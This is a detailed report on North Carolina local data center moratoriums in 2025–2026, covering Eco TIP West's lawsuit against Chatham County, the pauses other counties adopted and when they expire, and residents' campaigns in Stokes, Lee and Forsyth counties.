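Eco TIP West's *Complaint* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute, but only from the company's side. The county had not yet answered in court when North State Journal published *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* about a week after the filing.

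### The Moncure project

Eco TIP owns Triangle Innovation West, an industrial park of more than 400 acres in the southeast of the county. Its manager, Kirk Bradley, chairs the Sanford company Lee-Moore Capital and sits on the University of North Carolina's Board of Governors. The park is part of the Moncure Megasite, which state and county officials promote to large manufacturers. In 2018 the commissioners rezoned land there for heavy industry to help it qualify for a state list of ready-to-build sites.

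The company wants to build a data center of about 750 MW on the property and use it partly for cryptocurrency mining. That is roughly as much power as Charlotte's two hyperscale campuses would draw together. According to the company, Duke Energy studied the project in January 2025, found enough power for it and expects to supply it between 2028 and 2030.

Duke keeps a queue of customers that want very large amounts of power. In September 2025 it told Eco TIP that staying in the queue required proof of zoning. Eco TIP asked the county for a letter on October 27. Two days later its attorney, Patrick Bradshaw, emailed the county attorney that the project would lose its place without a letter by 5:30 that afternoon. He also mentioned an unnamed purchaser, so another company may build the data center.

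County staff replied the same day with a document titled "Zoning Interpretation" (permit number PL-25-1750). Under this interpretation, "data processing, hosting and related services" needed a special use permit unless the land was connected to public water and sewer, in which case the use was allowed by right. Duke wanted a clearer answer. On October 30, the local water utility confirmed that it could serve the site, and planning director Jason Sullivan issued an addendum confirming that data processing was a by-right use on nine parcels.

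Eco TIP also attached invoices for $11,313,768 to its complaint and listed 21 approvals from the county, the City of Sanford and state agencies. The approvals cover the demolition of an old industrial plant, grading, stormwater ponds, a retaining wall, water and sewer lines, a sign and road work. The company says they were all for the data center. However, the newest dates from June 2023, a year and a half before Duke's study, and most of the work would have prepared the land equally well for a factory, so the county could reasonably ask when the industrial park became a data center project.

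### How the county adopted the pause

The commissioners added a data center moratorium to the agenda at the start of their January 20 meeting, and five people spoke in favor of one during public comment. Eco TIP West alleges that commissioners had already settled the matter in private with opponents of data centers and had deliberately kept the company uninformed. It makes this allegation "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when they do not yet have proof. The company requested officials' emails and text messages in March and had not received them when it sued.

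The company has better evidence for what officials said in public, because the county recorded the meeting. When commissioners asked about legal concerns, County Manager Bryan Thompson said there were none unless the pause affected "active applications or projects", and added, "We don't have that presently." According to the company, Bradley had explained the project to Thompson by phone in October. Thompson may have meant that no permit application was pending, and the company's site plan did not arrive until three weeks after the meeting. But he also said "projects", and the board went ahead without hearing about the October letters.

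Thompson had suggested a pause of six to eight months. The commissioners preferred a year and scheduled the hearing for February 11, the earliest date that met the notice rules and suited all of them.

At 3:09 p.m. on the day of the hearing, Eco TIP submitted a site plan to the county's Appearance Commission, which reviews how projects look. Bradley then told the county commissioners that the company had spent more than $11.3 million and was exempt from the pause. Michael Smith, president of the county's economic development corporation, said a new data center would bring a $2 billion investment and $12 million in tax revenue to a county whose tax base was 90 percent residential. Twelve people spoke for the pause. The board adopted it unanimously and, according to the company, did not discuss the exemption.

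On February 18, the county's zoning administrator removed the site plan from the Appearance Commission's agenda because of the pause. Bradshaw sent the county a detailed request for an exemption on March 2. County Attorney Emily Meeker replied on March 17 that the Planning Department had "carefully reviewed" the request and determined that the project was not exempt. The company says she gave no explanation. On its web page *Data Center Moratorium*, the county says staff needed the pause to study water, energy, noise and pollution before any project got a permit.

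### Faults in the ordinance

Eco TIP made nine claims, two of them for attorneys' fees. The first was that the pause was void because the board had not followed the moratorium statute.

Part of this claim depends on a strained reading of the ordinance, which ends the pause by February 11, 2027, "or on approval of new zoning" rules. Eco TIP reads those words to mean that the county paused new zoning rules, which the statute does not authorize, rather than development approvals. The natural reading is that new rules would end the pause early. The ordinance also includes the sentence "All development approvals are subject to the Moratorium." The company argues that courts must resolve ambiguous land use rules in favor of the free use of property. The North Carolina Supreme Court applied that principle in *Schooldev East v. Town of Wake Forest* (2024), but it helps the company only if the ordinance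 is ambiguous.

The company has a stronger argument about the alternatives that the statute requires a board to describe. Chatham's ordinance has one sentence on them: "The County has looked at alternative solutions to a moratorium but found none." It names no alternatives, while Gates County's ordinance, though short, named two. Eco TIP suggested that Chatham could have changed its approval process for data centers and still recognized the company's rights.

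The company also objected to the stated problem, that data centers use a lot of electricity and water. It argues that a county cannot regulate either, because state regulators and Duke control electricity and the utility controls water. A county has other reasons to write zoning standards, including noise, which appeared on a staff slide at the hearing. The county would have been safer putting those reasons in the ordinance.

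Staff had planned four months of study and six to eight months to amend the zoning code. Eco TIP says an amendment can legally take less than 90 days, but that is the minimum for the formal steps and gives a court little evidence of how long the research and drafting take. Charlotte, which has far more staff, did not finish its own work in 150 days.

### The down-zoning claim

The down-zoning limit forbids a county to "initiate" a down-zoning as well as to enact one. Eco TIP's second claim is that the county had already broken this law by adopting a pause to write rules that would end a by-right use, because such a pause is the first step of a down-zoning.

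Thompson's remarks in January help the company's case. According to the company, he said the county needed a pause to add development standards that would end by-right approval of data centers in the heavy industrial district. Chair Amanda Robertson later described the aim more loosely, as guiding "where and how" data centers operate.

Even so, this claim is hard to accept. The School of Government's reading of the limit favors the county, since a pause does not amend any zoning rule, and the county could finish its study and adopt only standards that the law allows. If a court agreed with Eco TIP, almost any local government that paused to reconsider a by-right use could face the same claim, and the moratorium statute would be of little use in those places.

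### Vested rights, the exemption and permit choice

Three of the claims concern only this project. They would succeed or fail on the company's paperwork, even if the pause itself was lawful.

Eco TIP first claims a statutory vested right. It argues that the October letters were a development permit, which gave it the right immediately, without spending anything. But the law defines a development permit as a written approval that an owner needs before starting work. Staff called their document an interpretation, and the company had requested it to satisfy Duke. The company also argues that the interpretation became binding because nobody appealed it within 30 days. Even if so, the county would be bound only to its view that data processing was a by-right use in October 2025, and would not have approved any particular building.

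Eco TIP's other two claims depend on what it has spent. Under older court-made law, an owner can gain a vested right by spending substantial sums in good-faith reliance on a valid approval. The moratorium statute exempts development on nearly the same terms. The exemption looks like Eco TIP's best claim, because its older permits were plainly approvals and state law counts demolition and grading as development.

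The county still had reasonable replies. The permits may have been for a generic industrial site, in which case the company did not rely on them to build a data center. Vested rights can also lapse after 24 months without work, and the newest permit on the list was more than 31 months old when the pause began. Eco TIP says that it never stopped work for that long and kept spending after October 2025. Its invoices could settle this point more reliably than the list of permits.

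Eco TIP also made a permit choice claim, based on the site plan it filed hours before the vote. It argued that the county had to keep processing the plan under the old rules. The moratorium statute weighs against this claim because it gives applicants their choice of rules "when permit processing resumes", which means after the pause. The company also weakened the claim by pointing out that the zoning ordinance did not require the Appearance Commission's review and that the commission could not reject the plan. Those points make the submission look less like a permit application, although the company says county staff told it the review was required.

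### The federal civil rights claim

Section 1983, a federal civil rights law, lets people sue local governments that violate their constitutional rights. Eco TIP claimed that the county had arbitrarily deprived it of property without due process. It cited the alleged private meetings, the hurried vote and the board's silence about the exemption. It asked for a jury trial and more than $25,000 in damages, with the exact amount to be set at trial.

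The company first had to identify a property right that the county could take away, and it named its vested right to build. Without a vested right, most of the federal claim would probably fail too.

In October 2026 a federal judge in Tennessee largely dismissed a suit by DC BLOX, an Atlanta developer, over Nashville's data center moratorium, as Akers reported in *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro*. According to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*, one reason was that DC BLOX had been inconsistent about what kind of property interest it had. The dismissal was without prejudice, so the company may sue again. The decision does not bind a North Carolina court, and Eco TIP was at least specific about the interest it claimed.

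### What the judge decided

The published descriptions of the Chatham ruling do not quite agree on whom it covers. Law360's headline, *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*, describes a decision about one developer. According to the summary beneath it, the judge "rejected" the moratorium, which could mean that it no longer applies to anyone. The summary gives no legal grounds for the ruling and mentions neither damages nor an appeal.

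The ground matters more than the result, because each one would have different consequences:

| If the judge relied on | In Chatham County | In other places |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or inadequate statements in the ordinance | The pause is probably void for everyone, unless the board adopts a corrected one | A warning to boards that adopted equally thin ordinances |
| Down-zoning | The pause is probably void for everyone | A threat to pauses wherever data centers are a by-right use |
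| Money spent in reliance on older permits | Only Eco TIP's project is free of the pause | Relevant where a developer has permits and has started work |
| The October 2025 letters | Only Eco TIP's project is free of the pause | Relevant wherever staff have confirmed a use in writing |
| Permit choice | The county must process the site plan | Relevant where a complete application was pending |

The judge more likely exempted this project alone than struck down the whole ordinance. "Exempts" is a more specific legal term than "rejected," and a judge who had struck down the ordinance would not have needed to exempt anyone from it. The judge could have done both, ruling the pause invalid and adding that the project would be exempt in any case. The older permits and the $11.3 million seem the most probable grounds for an exemption.

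The county's next step is also unclear. A party to a civil case in North Carolina generally has 30 days to appeal a final judgment. If the judge had not yet decided the claim for damages, the ruling may not have been final, and the county might have to wait to appeal. On October 28, Robertson spoke at an event in Pittsboro where environmental groups asked Governor Josh Stein for a statewide moratorium, Taylor (2026) reported in *Chatham County Leaders and Environmental Activists Call for Statewide Data Center Moratorium*. So the board chair still supported a pause on data centers after the ruling.

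### Whom the ruling binds

Eco TIP sued in Superior Court, the state's main trial court. A decision there binds the company and Chatham County. Other Superior Court judges may find the reasoning persuasive but do not have to follow it. No other county's pause ended because of the decision. Only a published opinion from the North Carolina Court of Appeals or a decision of the state Supreme Court would bind trial courts statewide.

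In Chatham, the ruling could still apply if Eco TIP sells the land, because vested rights generally pass to later owners. That would matter to the purchaser in Bradshaw's email. Even with an exemption, the project would still need building permits, and the company says Duke will not have power for it before 2028.

Other developers could use the same arguments only if their circumstances are similar. In Clyde, nobody had inquired about a data center, so no company could show permits and invoices from before the pause. The legal risk is much greater where a developer has been preparing a site for years. There, a pause may stop every developer except the one that worries residents most, as in Rowan County.

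Local officials may not know whether a data center is already planned in their area. Duke wanted proof of zoning before it would keep Eco TIP in its queue, and it presumably asks other large customers for the same. Planners elsewhere may therefore have written letters like Chatham's for projects that no one has announced. A board that checks only its list of pending applications would miss these projects. Such a letter might not create a vested right, but it would make it hard for the county to claim later that it knew of no project.

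### Forsyth County's refusal

Commissioners in Forsyth County, which includes Winston-Salem, turned down a pause around October 1 because of the legal risk. They had already voted 5–2 on July 30 against a rezoning for a hyperscale data center in the town of Rural Hall, as Diaz (2026) reported in *Forsyth Commission votes down Rural Hall data center proposal*. That spring, residents had asked the town for a moratorium. Mayor Terry Bennett told them that Rural Hall had no authority to adopt one because it has no zoning ordinance of its own, WFAE reported.

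Refusing that rezoning left open what would happen on other land. In September, county staff said that data centers were already a by-right use in many nonresidential districts and that the down-zoning law limited new restrictions (Montgomery, 2026, *After rejecting one data center, Forsyth County confronts a harder question*).

Forsyth County Commissioner Dan Besse drafted a 180-day pause on large data centers, during which the county would review possible safeguards. Laissle (2026) reported in *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns* that the county attorney raised concerns about legal challenges and the proposal failed. The commissioners declined to send it to a public hearing. Besse said it lacked the support to get that far, according to Montgomery (2026) in *Forsyth rejects data-center moratorium; Besse’s draft details proposed safeguards*.

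The attorney had some reason for caution. The Chatham ruling had become public only recently, possibly less than two weeks earlier, and a county that loses a case over vested rights or permit choice must pay the developer's legal fees. Because Forsyth allowed data centers by right in some districts, a developer there could also have made Eco TIP's down-zoning argument.

But the moratorium statute expressly allows a pause, and Besse's was half as long as Chatham's and limited to large facilities. Charlotte also had by-right districts when it adopted its pause. If the Chatham judge only exempted one project, the ruling is a much stronger reason for Forsyth to identify existing permit holders and exempt them in its ordinance than to reject a pause altogether.

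A county can also be sued without adopting a moratorium. In January, commissioners in Stokes County, just north of Forsyth, overruled their planning board and voted 3–2 to rezone 1,844 acres for a data center project. More than a dozen property owners and two environmental groups sued to overturn the rezoning, alleging procedural, factual and legal errors, according to Inside Climate News' *In N.C., Stokes County Approves a Data Center Rezoning*. The rezoning did not survive a legal challenge. On July 13, the commissioners rejected the planning board's recommendation of a six-month moratorium, although many speakers at an overflowing meeting urged them to adopt it, WFDD reported in *Stokes commission rejects six-month data center moratorium* (2026).

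## New pauses and expiring ones, September to December 2026

### How the earliest pauses ended

Kings Mountain had planned to end its 182-day pause with an August 25 hearing on new rules. By June, staff had drafted an ordinance covering setbacks, screening, lighting, sound, building colors, fuel storage and on-site power generation. They had also consulted the company T5 Data Centers and an elected official from Loudoun County, Virginia, a center of the industry. Much of the draft matched Senate Bill 730, the pending state bill on data centers, according to GatherGov's *Kings Mountain, North Carolina Development News* (2026), an automated summary of council meetings.

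On July 28, Assistant City Manager Henry Earle told the council that the planning board recommended a 12-month extension, and that staff wanted to wait for the state bill rather than "get out in front of the state". When council member Heather Lemmond asked how close the city was to having its own ordinance, Earle said staff had something "pretty good" and could finish in two to three months, according to Cardinal & Pine's *A rural NC city delays its decision on data centers*. Council member Scott Neisler opposed an extension because he wanted the city to focus on economic development. The council put off its decision until August.

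The council evidently extended the pause. On September 30, WSOC-TV's *Residents to weigh in on data center future at Kings Mountain forum* (2026) described the city as having a one-year pause and announced a public forum for the following Monday. The end date is uncertain. Earle had said the issue would return to the council in February 2027, a year after the original vote, but a full 12-month extension would last until August 2027.

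Either way, the legal case for the extension is fairly weak. A pause may last only as long as needed to resolve the problem, and Earle had estimated two to three months. A renewal also requires new facts, so his better argument was that the ways data centers get their power had changed rapidly since February. A lawsuit still seems unlikely, because he also said an extension would not affect any inquiry the city had received.

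It is unclear what followed Brevard's 90-day pause, which the city manager had expected to run through July. In the spring, the council was considering changes to its land use rules. If it let the pause lapse without adopting any, a developer could apply under the code the council had considered inadequate in March.

Gates County's pause was still in force in early December 2026. The commissioners adopted it on December 17, 2025, according to a WUNC report cited in *North Carolina Moratoria*, so it should end on about December 16, 2026. The county held a workshop in May, close to the schedule in its ordinance. Citizen Portal's *Gates County workshop hears data-center briefing* (2026), an AI-written summary, reports that Joe Horace, an infrastructure specialist and former town manager, told officials that data centers were coming.

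Gates County's plan had left any vote for the last two months, and by early December there was no public report of new standards or an extension. Either would need a hearing advertised at least ten days beforehand, so notice of a December 16 hearing had to appear by December 6. If the pause ends before the county adopts either one, a developer could file under the old rules.

Other boards that revisited a pause before it ended also extended it. Surry County's two-year pause followed a 60-day one that commissioners had adopted by early June (Diaz, 2026, *Surry County enacts 60-day data center development moratorium*). The city of Durham, Swain County and Charlotte also extended theirs. Small planning staffs can't be the whole explanation, since Charlotte and Durham have large ones. These examples probably overstate how often boards extend their pauses, because an extension requires a public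 vote, while a pause can lapse without one.

### Permanent rules

Edenton, the seat of Chowan County in the northeast, almost adopted permanent rules without pausing applications first. Its planning board recommended a draft on October 5. Bowman Layton (2026), in *Edenton to weigh data center rules as nearby counties pause development*, gives the main terms:

- **Location:** only in Industrial Warehouse districts, with a major special use permit from the council
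- **Buildings:** at least 100 feet from residentially zoned property
- **Mechanical equipment:** at least 200 feet from homes
- **Buffer:** 50 feet of landscaping
- **Information from the applicant:** electricity demand, water use, noise, stormwater and other effects on public infrastructure

These setbacks could leave room for a large data center. On a square 40-acre site with residential zoning on every side, the 100-foot setback would leave almost 29 acres for buildings. Ed Stiver, an information technology professional who lives in the area, later recommended that the county require a 1,000-foot setback from homes. Under that rule, a square site with houses along every boundary would need to be larger than 92 acres to have any room for buildings.

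The electric grid may be a bigger obstacle than zoning. Stiver told county commissioners that the area lacked high-voltage lines, a natural gas pipeline and a robust fiber network, and that a large data center would need about 100 miles of new transmission line. He called this "a showstopper" but still wanted rules in place before any developer filed a plan.

Edenton's council unanimously removed the draft from its agenda on October 26. Council member Samuel Dixon said that the draft had surprised members and that they might prefer a moratorium (Bowman-Layton, 2026, *Edenton, Chowan County to consider data center moratoriums*).

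On November 16, commissioners in Pasquotank County, also in the northeast, went much further than Edenton's draft and adopted a new development ordinance that prohibits data centers. Later in the same meeting, they approved a one-year moratorium because staff thought the ban was unlikely to survive a legal challenge. County Manager Sparty Hammett called the ban "the most politically appealing" choice but said it did not protect the county's interests.

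According to Layton (2026), in *Pasquotank Commissioners adopt 12-month data center moratorium*, Hammett reasoned that state law lets a county regulate where and how development occurs but not prohibit a whole category of it. He added that an indefinite ban might violate the state and federal constitutions, and that the down-zoning law limits any new restrictions. He relied on Lovelady, who, in slides for a conference of county commissioners, answered "likely no" to whether a county can simply ban data centers.

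As written, Pasquotank's ordinance bans data centers of any size in the areas it covers. But if the moratorium ends without new standards, the county will have to rely on that ban, which its manager has publicly criticized, and a developer's lawyer could quote him.

The moratorium replaced one that the board had adopted on May 18, so together they could last 18 months. If a court treated the second as a renewal, the county would need to show new facts. It could reasonably cite Lovelady's analysis of data centers and zoning, which he published on September 16, after the county had drafted its ordinance. Staff plan to update the county's stormwater rules for large projects and to work on similar standards with Elizabeth City and neighboring counties.

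Other local governments changed their data center rules instead of adopting a moratorium. Commissioners in Davidson County, south of Winston-Salem, adopted stricter standards in October and rejected a moratorium after hours of debate (Laissle, 2026, *Davidson County adopts stricter data center rules, rejects moratorium*). Sanford and Lee County, next to Chatham County, updated their rules. WFAE's *Durham County joins a growing list of areas* (2026) quotes a local public notice warning that a moratorium would create a "legal quagmire".

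The Chatham lawsuit makes that worry understandable. But where data centers are already allowed by right, the down-zoning limit may make new standards legally riskier than a pause.

### Cary, Raleigh and Mooresville

Cary's 18-month pause is the longest in the Triangle. Council members wanted time to study how to regulate data centers, and Price reported that concerns about water and electricity had already led neighboring communities to consider pauses. The council plans to decide on an ordinance by February 2028.

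Raleigh had no pause in August but has since adopted a six-month one that ends on April 6, 2027, according to an updated regional list on WFAE's site. It probably began around October 6. It is only about a month longer than Charlotte's original 150-day pause, which proved too short.

Mooresville, north of Charlotte, unanimously adopted a 12-month pause on November 2. Developers had already withdrawn a plan for a large data center in the town. WFAE reported that town leaders wanted to balance business growth against environmental and electrical effects. WSOC-TV's *Mooresville approves 12-month ban on new data centers* (2026) quotes the town's news release, which mentions the many other jurisdictions with moratoriums and their concerns about electric capacity, water and noise. Other places' concerns are a weak legal basis for a pause, because the statute requires a board to state the problem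 that makes its own moratorium necessary. The ordinance itself may be more specific.

### Edenton and Chowan County

Edenton's council voted unanimously on November 10, with Dixon absent, to adopt a 60-day pause, two weeks after it dropped the draft rules. The pause exempts ordinary businesses' computer rooms. Staff were to spend the first 15 days reviewing existing rules and consulting utility and public safety officials, then begin research and drafting.

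Residents filled the chamber and an overflow room, and about 40 more people watched on Zoom. Joe Angelucci, who described himself as a retired banker with a 25-year career in finance, said 60 days was too short to write complex rules and coordinate them with the county. He also wanted developers to disclose their power demand, daily water use and cooling chemicals, without nondisclosure agreements. Town Manager Corey Gooden described the inquiries the town had received as "nothing substantial", according to *Edenton approves data center moratorium as residents call for stronger safeguards* (Bowman-Layton, 2026).

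Council members said when they adopted the pause that they would likely need much longer. This could make an extension harder to defend, because the need for more time would not be a new fact. The reported end date of January 10 could also be a problem, because it is 61 days after the vote and a pause of that length needs the longer public notice.

Chowan County's commissioners followed on November 23 with a one-year pause for the land outside Edenton's jurisdiction. They voted 3–2, a rare split, after debating whether a year was too long and whether the county might be sued. Chairman Bob Kirby and Commissioner Tony Shaffer voted no. The ordinance has nearly the same work schedule as Gates County's.

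County Planner Robert Daniel's reason for the pause was that the county's zoning ordinance does not mention data centers. Staff would have to fit an application into an existing category or declare the use unlike anything in the ordinance. "Either way, it's risky for the county," he said (Layton, 2026, *Chowan commissioners approve one-year moratorium on data centers*). A short amendment defining data centers might reduce that risk sooner, but the county would still need standards for noise, water and stormwater.

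Most speakers supported the pause. Mike Wolfe, who said he was neither for nor against data centers, worried about runoff into the sound and the noise of many diesel generators starting at once. Lisa Laws objected that nondisclosure agreements had kept earlier development prospects from residents until afterward.

Camden and Perquimans counties and Elizabeth City also had moratoriums by mid-November, according to a list that Layton gave from memory.

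### When the pauses end

The calendar below covers the main dates through February 2028, including those for two western towns with 12-month pauses. Where a board set only a length, the date is counted from its vote. Franklin adopted its pause on July 6, and Mayor Stacy Guffey said that no member of the board wanted a data center in town, according to The Franklin Press' *Franklin approves data center moratorium*. Hildebran's manager instead spoke of studying both the effects and the benefits, according to The Paper's *Hildebran imposes 12-month data center moratorium after months of public concern*.

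State law does not require a government to adopt new rules before its pause ends. The last column lists the work each government needs to finish to avoid returning to its old rules or seeking an extension.

| Pause ends | Place | Work to finish |
|---|---|---|
| About December 16, 2026 | Gates County | Standards for noise, setbacks, utility capacity and location |
| December 31, 2026 | Wendell | Definitions and standards for data centers and crypto mining |
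| January 10, 2027 | Edenton | Review of the October draft and any new zoning rules |
| February 11 | Chatham County | Zoning amendments, if the pause still applies after the court ruling |
| February 11 | Canton | Long-term rules that would cover the paper mill site |
| February 14 | Greensboro | Rules for data centers above 10 MW; the council is considering six more months |
| February or August | Kings Mountain | Final version of the draft ordinance |
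| February or March | McDowell County | Planning board's proposal on water, power, noise and the environment |
| March 23 | Boone | Standards for the industrial district that allows data centers |
| April 6 | Raleigh | Any new city rules |
| April 16 | Clyde | The town's study and any new rules |
| April 20–21 | Rowan and Orange counties | Land use standards; Orange also needs definitions |
| April | Apex | Decision on what the town's ordinance should allow |
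| Early May | Harnett County | Standards for judging conditional zoning requests |
| May | Durham (city and county) | A new ordinance, with adoption beginning in January |
| July | Franklin and Davie County | Any new local rules |
| August | Alamance County, Hildebran and Whiteville | Any new local rules |
| October 18 | Charlotte | Task force recommendations and code changes |
| November 2 | Mooresville | Review of zoning standards and any changes |
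| November 16 | Pasquotank County | Standards to replace the doubtful ban |
| November 23 | Chowan County | The county's first data center rules |
| December 21 | Swain County | Resident committee's work and a county ordinance |
| February 2028 | Cary | Council decision on an ordinance |

At least 13 of these pauses end between February and May 2027. Many of the governments need the same technical advice on noise, cooling and electrical load, so the model ordinance Durham's planners are helping to write could be useful well beyond the Triangle if they finish it on time. The two-year pauses in Surry, Edgecombe and Yadkin counties last into the summer of 2028, and Northampton County's 32-month pause ends in about January 2029.

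Durham County's temporary exemption could be a starting point for permanent rules. According to WFAE, a data center under 100,000 square feet must also use closed-loop cooling and have no diesel backup generators to qualify. Those conditions would exclude the evaporative cooling that worried the Haw River Assembly.

Commissioner Larissa Williamson said the county has no enforcement powers over electricity use and would struggle to check that a data center stayed within the load it had certified. Greensboro would face the same difficulty if it kept its 10 MW threshold in permanent rules. Either government could require owners to submit utility records as a condition of approval, but its attorneys would first have to decide whether state law allows that.

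## How residents organized, from local petitions to a campaign for a statewide freeze

Residents sometimes asked for a moratorium long before their board considered one. In December 2025, the month Gates County adopted its moratorium, opponents of a data center in Stokes County were already circulating a paper petition for one. The Stokes commissioners never agreed to one.

### Door-knocking, flyers and outside help

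Carolina Journal described Facebook groups, protests and petitions against data centers across the state. Organizers often had to start by telling people that a project existed. In Charlotte, members of the Party for Socialism and Liberation knocked on doors near the Hood Road site. Dana Alhasan, a member, told Carolina Public Press that many residents knew nothing about the project or had heard of it only from a neighbor or the group's petition. Carolina Public Press reported that Charlotte's pause would not stop the project, but the city's list shows Hood Road as the only known project the pause delayed.

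In Rowan County, residents started a petition and a website and filled local meetings. Mark Ortiz, who helped organize them, said people near the site were most concerned about noise, heat and water, while others objected to AI and cryptocurrency in general. Zoning ordinances can limit noise but do little to address general opposition to AI.

Clean Water for North Carolina, an established environmental group, helped the Stokes County campaign. In its flyer, *Project Delta Data Center* (2025), the group covered the developer's water and noise estimates, local asthma rates and the history of the land, gave the time and address of the hearing, and urged readers to contact the commissioners. It also used a paper petition (Clean Water for North Carolina, 2025) to ask the board to reject the rezoning and adopt a moratorium, so that the county could study data centers and consult the public.

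Other groups supplied technical and legal work that volunteers could rarely do themselves. Riverkeepers estimated water use in Charlotte and criticized the floor-area exemption in Durham County. In Stokes County, lawyers from the Southern Environmental Law Center and the Southern Coalition for Social Justice represented residents in court.

### The Lee County petition

By June 2026, residents could copy the arguments and the legal method from other places. *Petition for Immediate Moratorium in Lee County, NC* (2026), dated June 15, cites section 160D-107 and names Apex, Durham and Wendell as places that had used it. The petition collected 1,976 signatures.

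The petitioners' main complaint was secrecy. In August 2025, Trustwell Property Group presented plans for a business park with assembly and logistics jobs on about 430 acres along Lower Moncure Road. The planning board voted 4–3 against rezoning the land, but county commissioners approved the rezoning in September. According to the petition, nobody had mentioned a data center. In April 2026, the county and the city of Sanford adopted data center standards. On June 8, 48 days after the final vote on those standards, PointOne filed a site plan for a $900 million, 90 MW data center on the land. Staff could approve the plan without another vote by elected officials, and the petitioners expected a review meeting on June 25.

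The petitioners doubted that anyone could produce such detailed plans in 48 days. Their best evidence was their claim that utility studies for a power load that size typically take 12 to 24 months. Their other evidence was much weaker, such as a rail line on the property and the word "Vector" in one company's name. They acknowledged that the timing did not prove wrongdoing.

The petitioners had learned a lot about the statute. They suggested a pause of 90 to 180 days, supported by findings, and asked staff to determine whether the project was exempt. But they gave the notice period for the hearing as seven days, when a pause that long requires at least ten. A petition dated June 15 therefore could not have led to a lawful hearing on a 90-day pause before June 25.

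A pause also might not have changed the rules for PointOne. If its site plan was complete, permit choice would have let the company use the April standards when processing resumed. The petitioners cited a state law that lets governments revoke development approvals obtained through misrepresentation, but the legal definition of a development approval excludes rezonings.

The petitioners also objected to the fine for violating the data center standards. Staff had proposed $10,000 a day, but commissioners cut it to $100. The petitioners calculated that, at that rate, a company could violate the noise limit all year for $36,500. Raising the fine was a simpler remedy that didn't require a moratorium. Lee County and Sanford ultimately relied on updated rules instead of a pause.

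### Stokes County approves Project Delta twice

Project Delta is a proposed hyperscale campus on 1,844 acres along the Dan River in Walnut Cove, a town of about 1,500 people. The developer, Engineered Land Solutions of Charlotte, chose land next to Duke Energy's Belews Creek power plant. David Couch, a High Point developer, owns the site through a company that previously tried to build a solar farm there.

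At the rezoning hearing on January 12, 2026, more than 100 people filled the commissioners' chambers and others watched from an overflow room. Inside Climate News estimated the crowd outside at about 100, while Anderson described hundreds. Opponents said they had gathered more than 3,200 signatures, according to a later *Petition for Moratorium on ALL Data Center Development in Stokes County, NC* (2026).

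The board approved the rezoning 3–2. Commissioner Sonya Cox said residents wanted more sheriff's deputies, a new hospital, and water and sewer lines, but "nobody wants to make a sacrifice to get those things". Drew Nations, the developer's chief executive, estimated that the project would generate $40 million a year in property taxes on land that then generated less than $8,000, according to Business North Carolina's *Charlotte group’s data center plan wins Stokes County rezoning* (2026). Other accounts give a range of $20 million to $40 million, or roughly $440 to $890 per resident in a county of about 45,000 people. The estimate was speculative because the company had not named a tenant or presented a detailed site plan.

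Stokes County voters rejected both incumbent commissioners on the ballot in the March 3 Republican primary. Rick Morris, who had voted for the project, finished last of eight candidates, and residents interviewed for WFDD's *Data center approval looms over Stokes County primary results* (2026) blamed the data center vote. On March 12, residents and two environmental groups sued. The commissioners voided the rezoning on April 13 because the county had sent its legally required notices late, which County Manager Jeff Sanborn called "an oversight" in WHQR's *Stokes County voids data center rezoning after lawsuit* (2026).

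The developer and the opponents both had to start again. The planning board voted 6–1 to recommend a six-month moratorium, according to Southern Coalition for Social Justice's *What is going on with data centers in Stokes County, North Carolina?* (2026). When commissioners rejected the moratorium on July 13, Cox said it was unnecessary and that the board would not rush future decisions, WFDD reported.

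That night the board also voted 3–2 to allow data centers in heavy manufacturing districts through conditional zoning, which requires a board vote on every project. The Southern Coalition for Social Justice (2026), which represented the plaintiffs, objected that the new rules had no setbacks and no limits on generators or water use. Still, the vote requirement gave residents more protection than the January rules, which had also allowed data centers by right on a dozen other properties.

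The planning board voted 5–2 against the new application in August, according to WFAE's *Planning board again recommends denial of Stokes data center* (2026). At the final hearing on September 8, people who could not get inside sat in lawn chairs in the parking lot and listened over loudspeakers. Nations offered stricter standards for noise, water and power generation. The company had also paid for an archaeological review and promised to leave historically significant land alone, according to WHQR's *Stokes residents make final case ahead of data center vote* (2026).

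On September 14, the commissioners approved Project Delta again, by another 3–2 vote (Laissle, *Inside Stokes County’s latest vote on the Project Delta data center*, 2026). On November 23, they approved a 15-year agreement for the project, although residents had asked them to leave that decision to the incoming board (Laissle, *Stokes County commissioners approve 15-year agreement for Project Delta*, 2026).

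The incumbents who lost the primary were still in office for the rezoning vote, and they had less reason to fear voters. The new board may also find the rezoning hard to reverse, because returning the land to its old zoning would be a down-zoning. The campaign did not stop this project, but it delayed the rezoning by eight months and won better review of future projects.

### Rural Hall wins its vote

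The campaign in neighboring Forsyth County was over a smaller site, about 129 acres of farmland across from Rural Hall's town hall, where the Drox Group wanted to build a hyperscale campus called "Project Iron Spur". "No data center" signs appeared around the town. An online petition, *Oppose the Proposed Data Center Rezoning in Rural Hall, NC*, drew at least 4,010 signatures and listed objections including noise, light, traffic, property values and the loss of farmland. Anyone can sign an online petition, so the number doesn't measure opinion in the town.

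The Rural Hall town council unanimously passed a resolution against the rezoning in April. Resident Carole Newsome said the resolution would encourage the county to listen (Laissle, 2026, *Residents applaud Rural Hall council's stance against proposed data center*). In June, opponents filled the county planning board's meeting and an overflow room, and applauded when the board recommended denying the rezoning.

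Michael Foess, representing Drox, had promised the board noise below 60 decibels and nearly $80 million in tax revenue over ten years. He compared the choice to the one between Blockbuster and Netflix in 2007. Board member Lindsey Schwab accepted that the county "desperately" needed the money but questioned the burden on the surrounding community, according to Public Radio East's *Planning Board recommends denying rezoning for proposed Rural Hall data center* (2026).

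Less than two weeks later, the town council switched from opposing the data center to supporting it. The developer had promised in writing that Rural Hall could annex the site and collect taxes from it, and had increased the setbacks and removed some buildings from the plan. Mayor Terry Bennett said that if the county approved the project and the town did nothing, "we get nothing", according to WHQR's *Rural Hall drops opposition to proposed data center* (2026). Audience members shouted at him. His reasoning made sense if county approval was likely, but the council's support could have made approval more likely, even though its resolution was not legally binding.

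The county commissioners voted 5–2 against the rezoning on July 30, after six months of debate, more than 400 emails and dozens of speakers. Diaz reported that Commissioner Gray Wilson did not want to "cram it down everybody's throat". Several commissioners said they did not oppose data centers in general.

In November, Rural Hall voters voted out Bennett and a council member, Laissle reported in *Rural Hall voters unseat mayor, council member after data center dispute* (2026). The data center dispute is an obvious explanation, though voters may have had other reasons.

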